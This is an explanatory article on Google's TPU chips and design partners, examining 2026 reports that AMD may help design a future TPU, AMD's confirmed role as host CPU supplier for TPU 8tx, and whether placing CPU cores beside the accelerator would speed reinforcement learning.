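# AMD and Google's TPU design partners: the 2026 reports and the case for several vendors

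## What a TPU is and what a design partner does

A tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for training and running artificial intelligence models. Google began using the first one in its data centers in 2015 and announced the eighth generation in April 2026. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes TPUs as the longest-running family of custom AI chips. A custom chip, which engineers call an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), serves one customer's purpose, whereas Intel and Nvidia sell processors to anyone.

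For most of the TPU's history, Broadcom, an American chip company, has helped Google turn its designs into chips that can be manufactured, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has made them. More companies have since joined, and in August 2026 an analyst firm relayed market rumors that AMD, which sells both general-purpose processors and AI chips, might be next. How much such a report matters depends on which part of the work AMD would do.

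### What the chip computes

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by stored numbers called weights, and adds up the products to get its outputs. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs needs 256 × 256 = 65,536 multiplications and about as many additions. Current models do this over and over with far larger matrices.

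The first TPU had a separate physical circuit for each of those 65,536 multiplications. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a square grid of small cells, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The weights are loaded into the grid beforehand. Input numbers enter from the left and move across in step with the clock, while the running sums pass from cell to cell. This design, called a systolic array, saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than doing arithmetic, and the grid can read a number once and use it in many cells. With 700 million clock ticks a second and two operations per cell per tick, the grid could reach about 92 trillion operations a second.

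A GPU, the kind of chip Nvidia sells, is more general. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, it has thousands of arithmetic units that can run many sorts of program, but each calculation has to read its numbers from registers or shared memory and write the result back. A TPU avoids these reads and writes during a matrix multiplication, but it is less flexible and cannot, for example, run a word processor. Google's comparison slightly overstates the difference between today's chips. Most AI accelerators either started with systolic arrays or added them later, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. TPUs still leave out a lot of hardware, though. Control logic took up just 2% of the first TPU, and the compiler, not a hardware cache, manages the fast memory.

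These chips are used for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights by running examples through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. A single run can use thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. A user is often waiting, so response time matters as well as volume. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This involves a lot of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored.

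The first TPU handled inference only, and Google bought GPUs for training. TPUs have trained models since the second generation, in 2017.

### From idea to server

Jouppi and other Google engineers say it takes two to three years to design, fabricate and deploy an accelerator. Patel, Cozma and Wong (2023), in *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, say it generally takes four years to get from development to large volumes. Google and its design partners therefore decide who does what long before outsiders see a chip.

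Designing a TPU starts with the architecture, which sets how many systolic arrays the chip has, how much memory it has, and how it connects to other chips. Engineers then write the logic, which is code that describes how data moves through the chip on each clock tick. Software converts that code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Google has done this part from the beginning, but it had to build up the skill quickly. Norm Jouppi, who led the first project, recalled on a Google Cloud page that the company was hiring the team while it built the chip.

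Some circuits change little from one design to the next and are very hard to get right, so chip companies buy them as finished blocks. A common example is the SerDes (serializer/deserializer), which combines many parallel signals into one very fast outgoing stream and splits the incoming stream back into parallel signals. Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has six links to other TPUs, each carrying 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. According to Jon Peddie Research, Broadcom supplies its own SerDes for Google's chips. Marvell, another American designer of custom chips, lists SerDes, Arm processor cores and chip-to-chip connections among the blocks it can add to a customer's design.

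Buying a block saves time as well as effort. According to the handbook for its *2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting* (2026), Global Unichip (GUC), a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others, sent out for manufacture in early 2025 a block that connects a chip to the latest memory. A year later, GUC had proved the block in working silicon. A customer starting from scratch would have to fit that year, and the design work before it, into its own schedule.

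The next step is physical design, also called back-end design. Engineers decide where every gate and block sits on the silicon and how the wires run, then check that signals arrive on time and that power and heat stay within limits. The result is a layout file, and sending it to the factory is called "tape-out". Physical design has been the core of Broadcom's work for Google. Patel, Cozma and Wong describe the chips as primarily Google's design, with "varying amounts" of middle and back-end work from Broadcom.

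The handover can happen at several points. A chart from GUC shows customers handing over a specification, a netlist, a finished layout or even the masks that a factory uses to print the circuit. A company that receives a specification still has most of the engineering to do, while one that receives a finished layout has very little left. A news story may well call both of them Google's design partner.

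The foundry then makes the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* reported that Google would not name its foundry in 2017, but according to the SemiAnalysis account, TSMC made every TPU up to 2023.

A processor die needs memory close by. The first TPU used ordinary memory chips that delivered 34 gigabytes a second, which limited the performance of four of the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested on it in 2017. Since the second generation, Google has used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Ironwood has eight stacks, which together deliver 7,300 gigabytes a second. In 2023, SemiAnalysis named two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, as the suppliers.

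Putting the stacks that close to the processor requires advanced packaging, which joins separate pieces of silicon at high density so that they work as one chip. Ironwood's package holds two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), one of the two eighth-generation chips also has a smaller die, or chiplet, that combines results from different cores. Jon Peddie Research says Broadcom oversees both manufacture and packaging with TSMC.

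The board and the server come last. Google mounts four TPUs on a board and connects them to a host CPU, the general-purpose processor that sends them data and collects the results. The first TPUs plugged into servers with Intel processors. Google made them separate cards because tighter integration with the CPU might have delayed them. The host for the eighth generation is Axion, Google's own CPU. Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that this is the first time both chips of a generation have run on it.

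### Five roles that news reports blur

"Working with Google on the TPU" could describe a company at almost any of these steps. Five roles cover the cases that matter here.

| Role | What the company contributes | Who has usually held it for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Architect | Decides what the chip does and writes its logic | Google |
| Design partner | Turns the logic into a layout that a foundry can make, and often manages production | Broadcom |
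| Supplier of licensed circuit blocks | Provides finished pieces, such as SerDes, without responsibility for the whole chip | Broadcom, for high-speed links |
| Packager | Joins the dies and HBM in one package | TSMC |
| Host CPU supplier | Provides the processor that feeds the TPUs | Intel for the first TPU; Google itself for the eighth generation |

One company can hold several roles, as Broadcom does, and it is not always clear where one role ends and another begins. According to 2025 reports covered in TechPowerUp's *Google Teams up with MediaTek for Next-Generation TPU v7 Design*, MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, was handling input/output and peripheral parts while Google led the core design. That could mean MediaTek was responsible for a large share of the chip or was doing something closer to supplying blocks. People use "design partner" loosely for both.

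The five roles still differ greatly. A company can license a block to Google without ever seeing the full design, and it can sell Google thousands of host CPUs without working on the TPU. When assessing a claim about any vendor, including AMD, it therefore matters which role the claim describes and who is making it: the companies themselves, analysts and supply-chain reporters, or commentators drawing their own conclusions.

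### How a design partner earns its money

A design partner charges a fee for non-recurring engineering (NRE), which the Taipei Times (2026) defines as the one-time cost to research, design, develop and test a new chip. It also earns a margin on each chip. In a turnkey arrangement, the partner pays for manufacture, packaging and testing, then sells the finished chips to the customer for more than they cost.

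If the fee is F, the margin per chip m and the number of chips N, the partner takes in F + mN before its own engineering costs. If the fee were $100 million and the margin $500, to use invented numbers, the two payments would be equal at 200,000 chips. At two million chips, the margin would bring in $1 billion, ten times the fee. So for a chip that Google deploys in huge numbers, most of the partner's income comes from production, and a partner that did only the physical design would have a much smaller business.

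GUC's sales are an example of the split. In December 2025, 74% came from turnkey production and 25% from NRE. Production brings in more revenue but at a lower gross margin. GUC's overall gross margin fell from 32.4% to 24.8% in 2025, which the company attributed to a larger share of turnkey work. These percentages can't be used to estimate Broadcom's. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, also for SemiAnalysis, say that Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom and that Broadcom earns a high margin on the silicon.

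The partner carries some risk too. Marvell warns its investors that customers may refuse to pay NRE costs, or pay too little to cover them. The partner also earns its margin only as long as the customer keeps ordering. Alchip, a Taiwanese competitor, failed to win a major customer's orders in 2025, and its revenue fell 39% that year.

### How Broadcom became the usual partner

In 2013 Google's engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data centers, which would be very expensive with conventional CPUs. They designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months. Google said little about outside help, so it is uncertain who its first design partner was. A reader commenting on Babbage's chip-history newsletter reasoned that it would have been LSI, which Avago acquired in 2014 before buying Broadcom and taking its name.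 This is plausible, but only one reader's inference. The evidence from analysts is firmer. Barron's' *How Broadcom May Have Helped Make Google’s Latest AI Chip* (2020) reports that in August 2020 Harlan Sur of JPMorgan told clients that Broadcom had co-designed all four generations of TPU up to then. Sur added that Broadcom had already started on the fifth while the fourth was going into production, an overlap that helps explain why the partnership lasted. By June 2024 JPMorgan's count had reached seven generations, according to *Broadcom has recently won Google’s next-gen AI ASIC chip design* (2024). Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a regulatory filing from April 2026, confirms the partnership and discloses a long-term agreement for Broadcom to "develop and supply" future TPUs.

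## What was reported about AMD, and how well it is supported

The reports that AMD is helping to design a TPU go back to a few sentences in one note, which SemiAnalysis sent to clients in August 2026. Neither Google nor AMD has confirmed the project, and no filing like Broadcom's supports the claim. Both companies have confirmed a smaller arrangement, announced in November, in which AMD supplies the host CPUs for one version of the eighth-generation TPU.

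### The SemiAnalysis note

An excerpt from the note reached investors on a Friday, apparently August 14. An X user named Sean posted a passage from it, and on August 16 Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU* quoted that passage. SemiAnalysis wrote that "market chatter" suggested Google was working with AMD on "a TPU project in the v10 generation", meaning the tenth. The latest generation Google has announced is the eighth.

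"Market chatter" means talk among people in or around the chip industry, which SemiAnalysis passed on without claiming to have confirmed it. The phrase doesn't specify how many people were talking, whether any of them worked for Google, AMD or a supplier, or whether they knew something or were guessing. "Working with" Google is just as vague, since it could mean that AMD is laying out an entire chip or licensing a single block.

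The rest of the passage is SemiAnalysis's reasoning about what Google might want from AMD. It pointed to AMD's strength in advanced packaging, especially SoIC, TSMC's method for stacking chiplets directly on top of one another. It also said AMD's CPU designs "could also be a draw", because Google and its customers want TPUs with CPU cores in the same package for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis stated this demand for CPU cores without a hedge, and it could be real even if Google never hires AMD. The demand also makes the rumor easy to invent, because anyone who knew about it could have guessed at AMD, which already sells a chip of that kind.

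There is some reason to take SemiAnalysis seriously. The firm says it told clients in August 2025 about large upward revisions to TPU orders for 2026, well before most investors expected them. But this is the firm's own account, and it concerns order volumes, which leave evidence at many more suppliers than a design contract for a chip that is years away.

The share prices are not useful for judging the rumor. Broadcom's shares fell 5.9% that Friday and AMD's rose 6.5%, and many investors concluded that AMD was taking Google's business from Broadcom. The investment newsletter Daily H.E.A.T., whose author had read a longer excerpt, found three unrelated items in it. First, SemiAnalysis had cut its 2026 estimate for Broadcom because of trouble with a packaging process. Second, it had cut expected TPU output for 2027 and shifted packaging capacity in its model toward Meta and OpenAI, which are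 also Broadcom customers. The third item was the AMD chatter, and nothing in the excerpt connected it to either cut. Bank of America also published a critical note on Broadcom that day, so the share price moves had more than one cause.

### How the rumor spread

Tom's Hardware opened its article by writing that Google "has teamed up with AMD", according to the note, which is a firmer claim than "market chatter". It then added its own argument that AMD was unlikely to build the standard v10 training or inference chip, because Google has developed nine generations of TPU with Broadcom as the silicon designer and hardly needs AMD for a conventional one. It argued that Google more likely wanted something a CPU maker could offer, such as CPU cores, programmable logic (circuits that can be reconfigured after manufacture), chip-to-chip connections or packaging expertise.

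This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that Google takes on a partner only for skills it can't already get. The 2025 reports about MediaTek suggest otherwise, since Google was reportedly giving MediaTek part of a conventional TPU even though it already had Broadcom as a partner. If Google wanted a lower price or more engineers, it could also give AMD a conventional chip.

Later articles did not always separate what the SemiAnalysis note said from speculation. On August 17 tbreak credited SemiAnalysis with the view that AMD was unlikely to build the standard v10 chips, but the passage quoted from the note does not contain that view. A day later, Zhitongcaijing's *Rumor has it that Google (GOOGL.US) will join hands with AMD (AMD.US)* (2026) presented chatter as a forecast, reporting that SemiAnalysis believed Google would use AMD to design the tenth generation. By August 19 a TLDR newsletter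 (2026) stated the collaboration as fact in its subject line, "Google collabs with AMD on TPU". Other outlets were more careful. *传闻谷歌找上 AMD，扩展 TPU v10 合作对象* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, described a market rumor in a leaked SemiAnalysis report, and TrendForce's *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race* included the qualifier "if confirmed".

The number of articles can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Reports* (Patrizio, 2026), a Network World article, attributed the story to "a number of industry reports". Its links lead to Tom's Hardware and Sean's post, which amount to one source because Tom's Hardware took the passage from Sean.

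Patrizio also linked to an item about a note from Wedbush Securities, an American investment firm. Wedbush was reacting to the SemiAnalysis note, so its comments are not independent evidence that the project exists. As Zhitongcaijing quoted the note, the Wedbush analyst Matt Bryson called the story a rumor and thought it would be notable if Google had picked AMD over Broadcom, Marvell or Intel. His main point was that the rumor alone showed how valuable custom design skills and reusable circuit blocks had become. Webull carried a later Bryson note, written after Google's agreement with Marvell, which still referred to a series of "news and rumors".

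### What the companies have said since

Neither Google nor AMD had commented by August 17, according to tbreak. AMD's next obvious opportunity to comment was its November 3 call with financial analysts. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, discussed record sales of EPYC, its server CPU line, and said OpenAI had chosen EPYC hosts for its first custom accelerators. Su also discussed AMD's agreement to buy Taalas, which develops specialized inference chips. The article doesn't mention a TPU project with Google.

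That silence is only weak evidence against the rumor. Chip companies rarely discuss a customer's unannounced product, and a v10 chip would probably be at an early stage. Continued silence would be stronger evidence later, because AMD would find it hard to keep a large production agreement out of its financial reports.

AMD's record in custom chips doesn't settle the matter either. The company has designed custom processors for years, including those in Sony's PlayStation and Microsoft's Xbox consoles. It also builds and sells its own large AI accelerators. Su said that the newest, the MI455X, began shipping in volume in the third quarter, with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle among the lead customers. But AMD apparently hasn't built an AI accelerator to another company's architecture. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that AMD has a custom silicon team but wrote that a TPU would be its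 first real involvement in a custom AI chip.

Google also has a reason to be cautious about AMD, which sells chips that compete with the TPU. A partner responsible for the full layout would see much of the TPU's design. Licensing a CPU block from AMD would expose much less of it.

### The confirmed arrangement: TPU 8tx

Google announced a system called TPU 8tx on November 9, 2026. Vahdat (2026) pointed out in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that, with these two new systems, Google had introduced four TPU systems in one year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, the training chip that Google announced in April. Google changed the network that joins the chips and replaced its own Axion host CPU with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC.

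Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, describes the 8tx as a system for confidential inference and small-scale training, aimed at governments and regulated companies. The page lists the system as "coming soon", but AMD's announcement, as relayed by Gibson (2026) in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, said EPYC processors are "now powering" its host infrastructure.

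Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a processor is using it. A cloud company can encrypt a customer's files on disk and on the network, but a processor normally has to work on unencrypted data, so someone who controls the server's underlying software might be able to read that data from memory. With AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), the processor encrypts the memory of each virtual machine (a customer's isolated share of a server) and keeps the keys in its own hardware, where the cloud company's software can't reach them.

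An accelerator complicates this, because prompts and model weights have to leave the protected CPU memory to reach it. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the 8tx system first checks each TPU's identity and security settings, and only a TPU that passes gets direct access to the protected memory. AMD says the prompts, weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU. While the TPU is computing, hardware isolation keeps other users and software away from the data. Google claims that this causes almost no loss of performance. TechRadar notes that important security details remain unpublished, so outsiders can't yet test how strong the isolation is.

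Google hasn't explained why it passed over Axion. TechRadar infers from Google's documentation that using Axion would have required Google to qualify a new chain of security hardware before selling a product that depends on customers' trust. Every type of confidential virtual machine that the documentation lists as supported runs on AMD's SEV or Intel's equivalent, TDX, and none runs on Axion. AMD and Intel processors use the x86 instruction set, while Axion uses Arm's.

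This explains x86 but not AMD in particular, since Intel is on the same list. AMD's existing work with Google partly explains AMD. AMD says Google's security experts have closely reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor, and that SEV already protects several Google Cloud services. AMD also supplies the EPYC processors in Google's C4D cloud machines, which have had a confidential option and have been generally available since June 2025.

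Google also chose an older EPYC, from a family launched in October 2024, over AMD's newest, Venice. A practical reason, according to ServeTheHome, a server hardware site that TechRadar cites, is that the TPU 8t couldn't use the extra speed of Venice's PCIe, the standard link between a processor and the cards in a server. Venice supports the sixth generation of PCIe, but the TPU 8t connects to its host through the fifth.

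### Why a host CPU is not a TPU design

The 8t and the 8tx show the difference between supplying the host processor and designing the accelerator. They use the same accelerator silicon, one with an Axion host and the other with an EPYC host, so Google could swap the host without redesigning the chip. The EPYC processors sit in their own sockets and communicate with the TPUs over a standard link. TechRadar found no indication in the November announcements that AMD helped design the accelerator.

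AMD also commonly supplies host CPUs. More than ten large cloud companies and AI laboratories use EPYC as a host CPU, including in systems built around Nvidia's GPUs, according to *AMD, 구글 AI 반도체에 서버용 CPU 공급…AI 인프라 협력 확대* (박, 2026). A company can use different suppliers for hosts and custom chips. OpenAI, for example, chose AMD's hosts for its first custom accelerators, but its publicly announced partner for a custom chip, Jalapeño, is Broadcom.

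The 8tx should raise confidence in the August rumor only slightly. The security checks between CPU and TPU required more cooperation than an ordinary sale, and TechRadar thinks they lend some credence to future joint work. But Google was already a large EPYC customer and would have had reason to buy these processors with or without a v10 project. The August rumor may have been a garbled account of the 8tx, which the companies were presumably working on by then. The note's reference to v10 counts against that explanation, though people get such details wrong when they pass on a rumor.

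### Where AMD would fit among the five roles

SemiAnalysis's wording doesn't settle which of the five roles AMD would have, and different evidence would confirm each of them.

| Role | What the report would mean | What would confirm it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | AMD helps decide what the chip computes and writes some of its logic | A statement from Google that it shared the architecture work | None |
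| Design partner | AMD turns Google's logic into a layout and perhaps manages production | A development or supply agreement in a filing, or custom-chip revenue that AMD attributes to Google | Market chatter that could be read this way |
| Supplier of licensed circuit blocks | AMD provides CPU cores or connections, and another company completes the chip | A license agreement, or technical documents that identify AMD's cores in the TPU | SemiAnalysis's suggestion that AMD's CPU designs could attract Google |
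| Packager | AMD contributes expertise in joining or stacking the chiplets | A statement from Google, AMD or TSMC about who designed the package | SemiAnalysis's remark about AMD's packaging strength |
| Host CPU supplier | AMD sells Google separate processors that feed the TPUs | An announcement from either company | Confirmed for TPU 8tx; nothing announced for v10 |

Some arrangements would span more than one of these roles. For example, AMD could sell Google a finished CPU chiplet, which another company could place beside Google's compute dies. AMD would then supply the host processor inside the TPU's package without having laid out the accelerator. If AMD took the packaging role, it would probably only design the packaging, because SoIC is TSMC's process and TSMC would still physically stack the dies.

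SemiAnalysis's wording suggests a substantial role, since "first real involvement" in a custom AI chip would be an odd way to describe a simple license. The attractions it listed fit a narrower role, in which AMD supplies the CPU part and helps join it to Google's silicon. AMD's role would greatly affect its income, because a company that licenses a block may earn only a fee or a small royalty instead of a margin on every TPU. Daily H.E.A.T. notes that nobody has disclosed the scope, price or volume of AMD's work, or whether it would replace any of Broadcom's.

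The newsletter also raises a difficulty for the CPU explanation, since Google already has its own CPU, Axion. If Google only wanted general-purpose cores next to the accelerator, it could try to use Axion's. AMD would have to offer something more, such as compatibility with x86 software or experience putting CPUs and accelerators in one package.

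## The hybrid TPU: why put CPU cores beside the accelerator

SemiAnalysis wrote that Google and its customers want a hybrid TPU, with CPU cores in the accelerator's package, for reinforcement learning (RL). RL needs both kinds of processor, but they don't have to share a package. Sharing one mainly reduces the time data takes to travel between them, which is usually a tiny part of the total training time when labs train language models to use tools.

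### One round of reinforcement learning

Suppose a lab is training a model to fix software bugs. One round goes roughly like this:

1. A CPU converts the bug report into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model reads, and sends them to a TPU. (Data crosses from CPU to TPU.)
2. The TPU runs the model, which generates an action, such as a command to run the project's tests. (TPU to CPU.)
3. A CPU runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project, and sends back the output. (CPU to TPU.) Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model finishes its attempt.
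4. A program on a CPU scores the attempt, for example by running tests the model hasn't seen. If a second model does the scoring, the text has to cross to a TPU again.
5. TPUs adjust the weights according to the scores and send the new weights to the TPUs that generate attempts. (TPU to TPU.)

Engineers call the first four steps the rollout, which often takes much longer than the weight update. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model and a set of real software bugs, rollout took 81.8% of the total time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as training.

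Much of that time is spent generating text, so it doesn't measure how much work the CPUs do. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) measures text generation and CPU work separately for agents that have finished training. One coding agent spent 38% of its time running commands and Python code on one benchmark and 25% on another. An agent that summarized documents with a CPU program spent about half its time running that program, while a third agent spent 88% of its time running the language model. On a system with a faster GPU, the bottleneck moved toward the CPU, because the GPU shortened only its own part of the work. Faster TPUs would have the same effect, which is a good reason to expect Google to want more CPU capacity.

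### How many CPUs Google puts beside its TPUs

According to tbreak's summary of the Tom's Hardware article on the AMD rumor, seventh-generation systems have one Intel Xeon for every four TPUs, and TPU 8i systems have one Axion for every two. tbreak also credits SemiAnalysis with the view that one CPU per accelerator is best in some cases, without specifying which.

Google's own statements fit the figure for the 8i. Vahdat wrote that Google had "doubled the physical CPU hosts per server" for this chip. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Google's talk, also lists two TPUs per Axion CPU. An 8i tray holds four TPUs, so it would have two CPUs. Neither source describes a similar change for the 8t, the training chip.

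The figure for the seventh generation, Ironwood, is harder to confirm. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists four TPUs, 224 virtual CPUs and 960 GB of memory for each virtual machine, so four TPUs do share a host. But the page also lists two NUMA nodes, which are groups of cores that each have their own nearby memory. Two nodes often mean two physical processors, although a single large processor can also appear as two. If Ironwood's host has two Xeons, Google already had one processor for every two TPUs, and for the 8i it might have split one two-processor host into two hosts without adding processors.

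That could still be useful. Google Cloud warns Ironwood customers that work can slow down when a program on one node uses resources attached to the other, and Vahdat says the 8i design uses NUMA to isolate workloads. But it would differ from doubling the number of CPUs.

The ratio of processors to TPUs also doesn't show how large each processor is. Four TPU v5e chips, which are older and much less powerful than Ironwood, shared 112 virtual CPUs on a 64-core AMD processor, according to SemiAnalysis. That is 28 per TPU, half of Ironwood's 56, even though the ratio was one to four in both cases. The v5e also shows that AMD was supplying processors for TPU hosts well before the TPU 8tx.

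Analysts see the same trend across the industry. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* estimates that AI data centers now have one CPU for every four to eight GPUs and argues that agents and RL will raise the share of CPUs. Burke (2026), of the research firm Futurum, sees the ratio moving back toward one to one. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis named RL and AI-assisted programming as the main causes of the sharp rise in demand for CPUs.

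All this is evidence that Google needs more CPUs, but not that it needs them inside the TPU's package. It can also put more Axions in each server. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Axion removed a "host bottleneck", which they attribute to slow data preparation. Patrizio cited their article as evidence of a different problem, a considerable lag when data moves from one chip to the other. More or faster CPU cores would speed up data preparation wherever Google put them.

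For some work, Google is removing the CPU from the data path. Gupta and Mugazambi describe how the 8t can move data directly between its memory and a network card or storage system. This suits large training runs, where the CPU would only pass data along. In RL, the CPU does part of the work itself, so it can't be bypassed.

### When a shared package saves time

The time for one attempt is roughly

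T = A + C + n × d

where A is the total time on the accelerator, C the total time on the CPU, n the number of crossings and d the delay per crossing. Putting the same CPU cores in the package reduces only d. Patrizio noted that nobody outside the companies knows by how much. For illustration, suppose a crossing takes 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) between separate chips and 1 microsecond within a package.

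A coding agent might take 150 actions. If the TPU takes one second to generate each action and each tool call lasts a tenth of a second, A is 150 seconds and C is 15 seconds. With two crossings per action, n is 300. By contrast, a small neural network that controls a simulated robot might run for a million steps, each taking 5 microseconds on the TPU and 5 on the CPU.

| | Coding agent | Robot simulator |
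|---|---|---|
| Accelerator time (A) | 150 s | 5 s |
| CPU time (C) | 15 s | 5 s |
| Crossings (n) | 300 | 2,000,000 |
| Total, separate chips | 165.003 s | 30 s |
| Total, shared package | 165.0003 s | 12 s |

The shared package makes the simulator run 2.5 times as fast, but it saves the coding agent only 2.7 milliseconds, or less than 0.002% of its total time.

With these numbers, a shared package saves 18 microseconds per action, which cuts the total by at least a tenth only if the whole action takes 180 microseconds or less. A large language model usually takes milliseconds to generate a single token, and an action can be hundreds of tokens long.

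A tenth of a second per tool call is also fairly short. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran fixed sequences of 150 coding actions on four kinds of system, from simple containers to cloud virtual machines. Excluding the model's own time and scoring, a sequence took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest, or about 0.16 to 0.28 seconds per action, including startup. The 19-second gap is some 7,000 times what the shared package saved in the example. Graviet and colleagues all work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of sandbox matters. But the time spent on crossings looks trivial even compared with their fastest result.

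The sandboxes may not run on the TPU's host. A lab can put them on separate machines elsewhere in the data center, in which case CPU cores inside the TPU's package would not shorten the path between the sandboxes and the TPU.

The example could understate the benefit in two ways. First, the host CPU might have to direct the TPU at every token. At 500 tokens per action, the coding agent would then make about 150,000 extra crossings, and the shared package would save around 1.4 seconds, still under 1%. Second, some crossings carry a lot of data. A command is at most a few kilobytes, but a simulator might send a gigabyte of camera images, which would take about 15 milliseconds over fifth-generation PCIe. If that happened at every step, a faster connection would help a great deal.

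Some simulators run on the TPU instead of a CPU, though. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google built the eighth generation to run world models such as Genie 3, in which a neural network generates the environment where an agent practices.

### What software can do instead

The formula describes one attempt, but a TPU doesn't have to sit idle while that attempt waits for a tool. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a training system that runs many attempts at once, so the accelerator generates text for some while others wait on tool calls that can last seconds. *Part II* (2025) reports that this kind of scheduling, in a system called ROLL Flash, cut training time from 10.22 hours to 8.32 on software bugs and from 13.37 to 8.44 on simulated household tasks.

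Other methods shorten or avoid the tool calls. *BunshinRL* (2026) stores the results of tool calls that several attempts share, and runs a predicted call while the model is still generating text. *ProRL Agent* (2026) sends shell commands over a direct connection instead of through the usual extra terminal program.

These methods have limits because, in synchronous training, the next weight update has to wait for the slowest attempt, so one long tool call can hold up the whole batch. Failures can be worse. *RollArt* (2025) reports that when environments timed out, resetting them took up 78% of rollout time. A hybrid chip wouldn't fix either problem, because the delay comes from the tool or the environment, not from the link between the processors.

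AMD doesn't treat a shared package as a requirement for RL. Its TPU 8tx announcement, as relayed by TMTPost's *AMD：第五代EPYC处理器为谷歌TPU 8tx提供主机基础设施*, lists RL among the system's uses, and the 8tx's EPYC processors are in separate sockets.

A hybrid chip therefore makes most sense for fast simulators with small models, or for work that moves a lot of data between the processors. It might also save power and space. tbreak mentions power efficiency as a benefit, and moving data a shorter distance takes less energy, but no published figures show how much a hybrid TPU would save.

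### What AMD and Nvidia have already built

*Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to connect a CPU to an accelerator. In a loosely coupled system, they have separate memories and communicate over PCIe, as in the TPU 8tx. In a closely coupled system, they share a board and a much faster link, and each can address the other's memory. In a tightly coupled system, they share a package and a single physical memory.

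AMD's MI300A tightly couples x86 Zen 4 CPU cores with GPU chiplets, and both use the same HBM. The GPU can read the CPU's results without copying them to another memory. AMD builds the chip partly with SoIC, the stacking method that SemiAnalysis singled out. AMD has therefore already had to work out how to power, cool and connect CPU and accelerator chiplets in one package.

However, Google couldn't simply replace the GPU chiplets with its own. Its compute die would need a connection that matches AMD's, and the two processors would need a way to keep shared memory consistent between them. CPUs and GPUs usually do this partly through hardware caches. TPUs leave out much of that hardware, so Google might have to add some of it or settle for a simpler kind of memory sharing.

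Nvidia's GH200 closely couples one Hopper GPU with one Grace CPU, which has 72 Arm cores and up to 480 GB of its own memory, according to *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024). The two are in separate packages on one board, connected by a link that carries up to 900 GB a second in both directions combined, about seven times as much as fifth-generation PCIe. This design gives much of the benefit of a shared package while leaving the GPU's package free for the GPU and its HBM. Nvidia can also change the number of CPUs per GPU by redesigning the board instead of the chip.

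Vellaisamy and colleagues compared the GH200 with GPUs connected over PCIe, using four small language models. With large batches (many requests at once), the GH200 processed prompts for one of the models 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast as the PCIe systems. But with small batches, its GPU often had to wait for the CPU to give it work, and this remained true up to batch sizes four times as large as on the PCIe systems, partly because of the Grace CPU's performance. So a close connection doesn't help much if the CPU is slow. This favors AMD's cores if they are faster than the alternatives, but Google could also get fast AMD cores by buying ordinary EPYC processors.

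### Objections to a hybrid chip

A shared package fixes the ratio of CPU cores to accelerators for the life of the chip. CPU work takes from about an eighth of the time to half of it, which suggests that agents' needs vary a lot, so any single ratio would leave cores idle in some jobs and run short in others. With separate chips, a customer can add CPU machines as needed, and Google Cloud already rents out Axion, Intel and AMD machines alongside TPUs. A hybrid could instead use its own cores only for quick, frequent tasks and leave long tool calls to other machines. This is probably the best way to use one, but it would need fewer cores and suit fewer customers.

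Memory may be a bigger problem. *MCP-Universe RL* found that setting up environments for agents is limited by CPU capacity and host memory. An Ironwood host has 240 GB of ordinary memory for each TPU, which is not far below the 288 GB of HBM on a TPU 8i. If the CPU cores shared the HBM, as they do in the MI300A, the agents' sandboxes would compete with the model for some of the most expensive memory in the server. Google could also connect ordinary memory to the package, but that would make the package more complicated.

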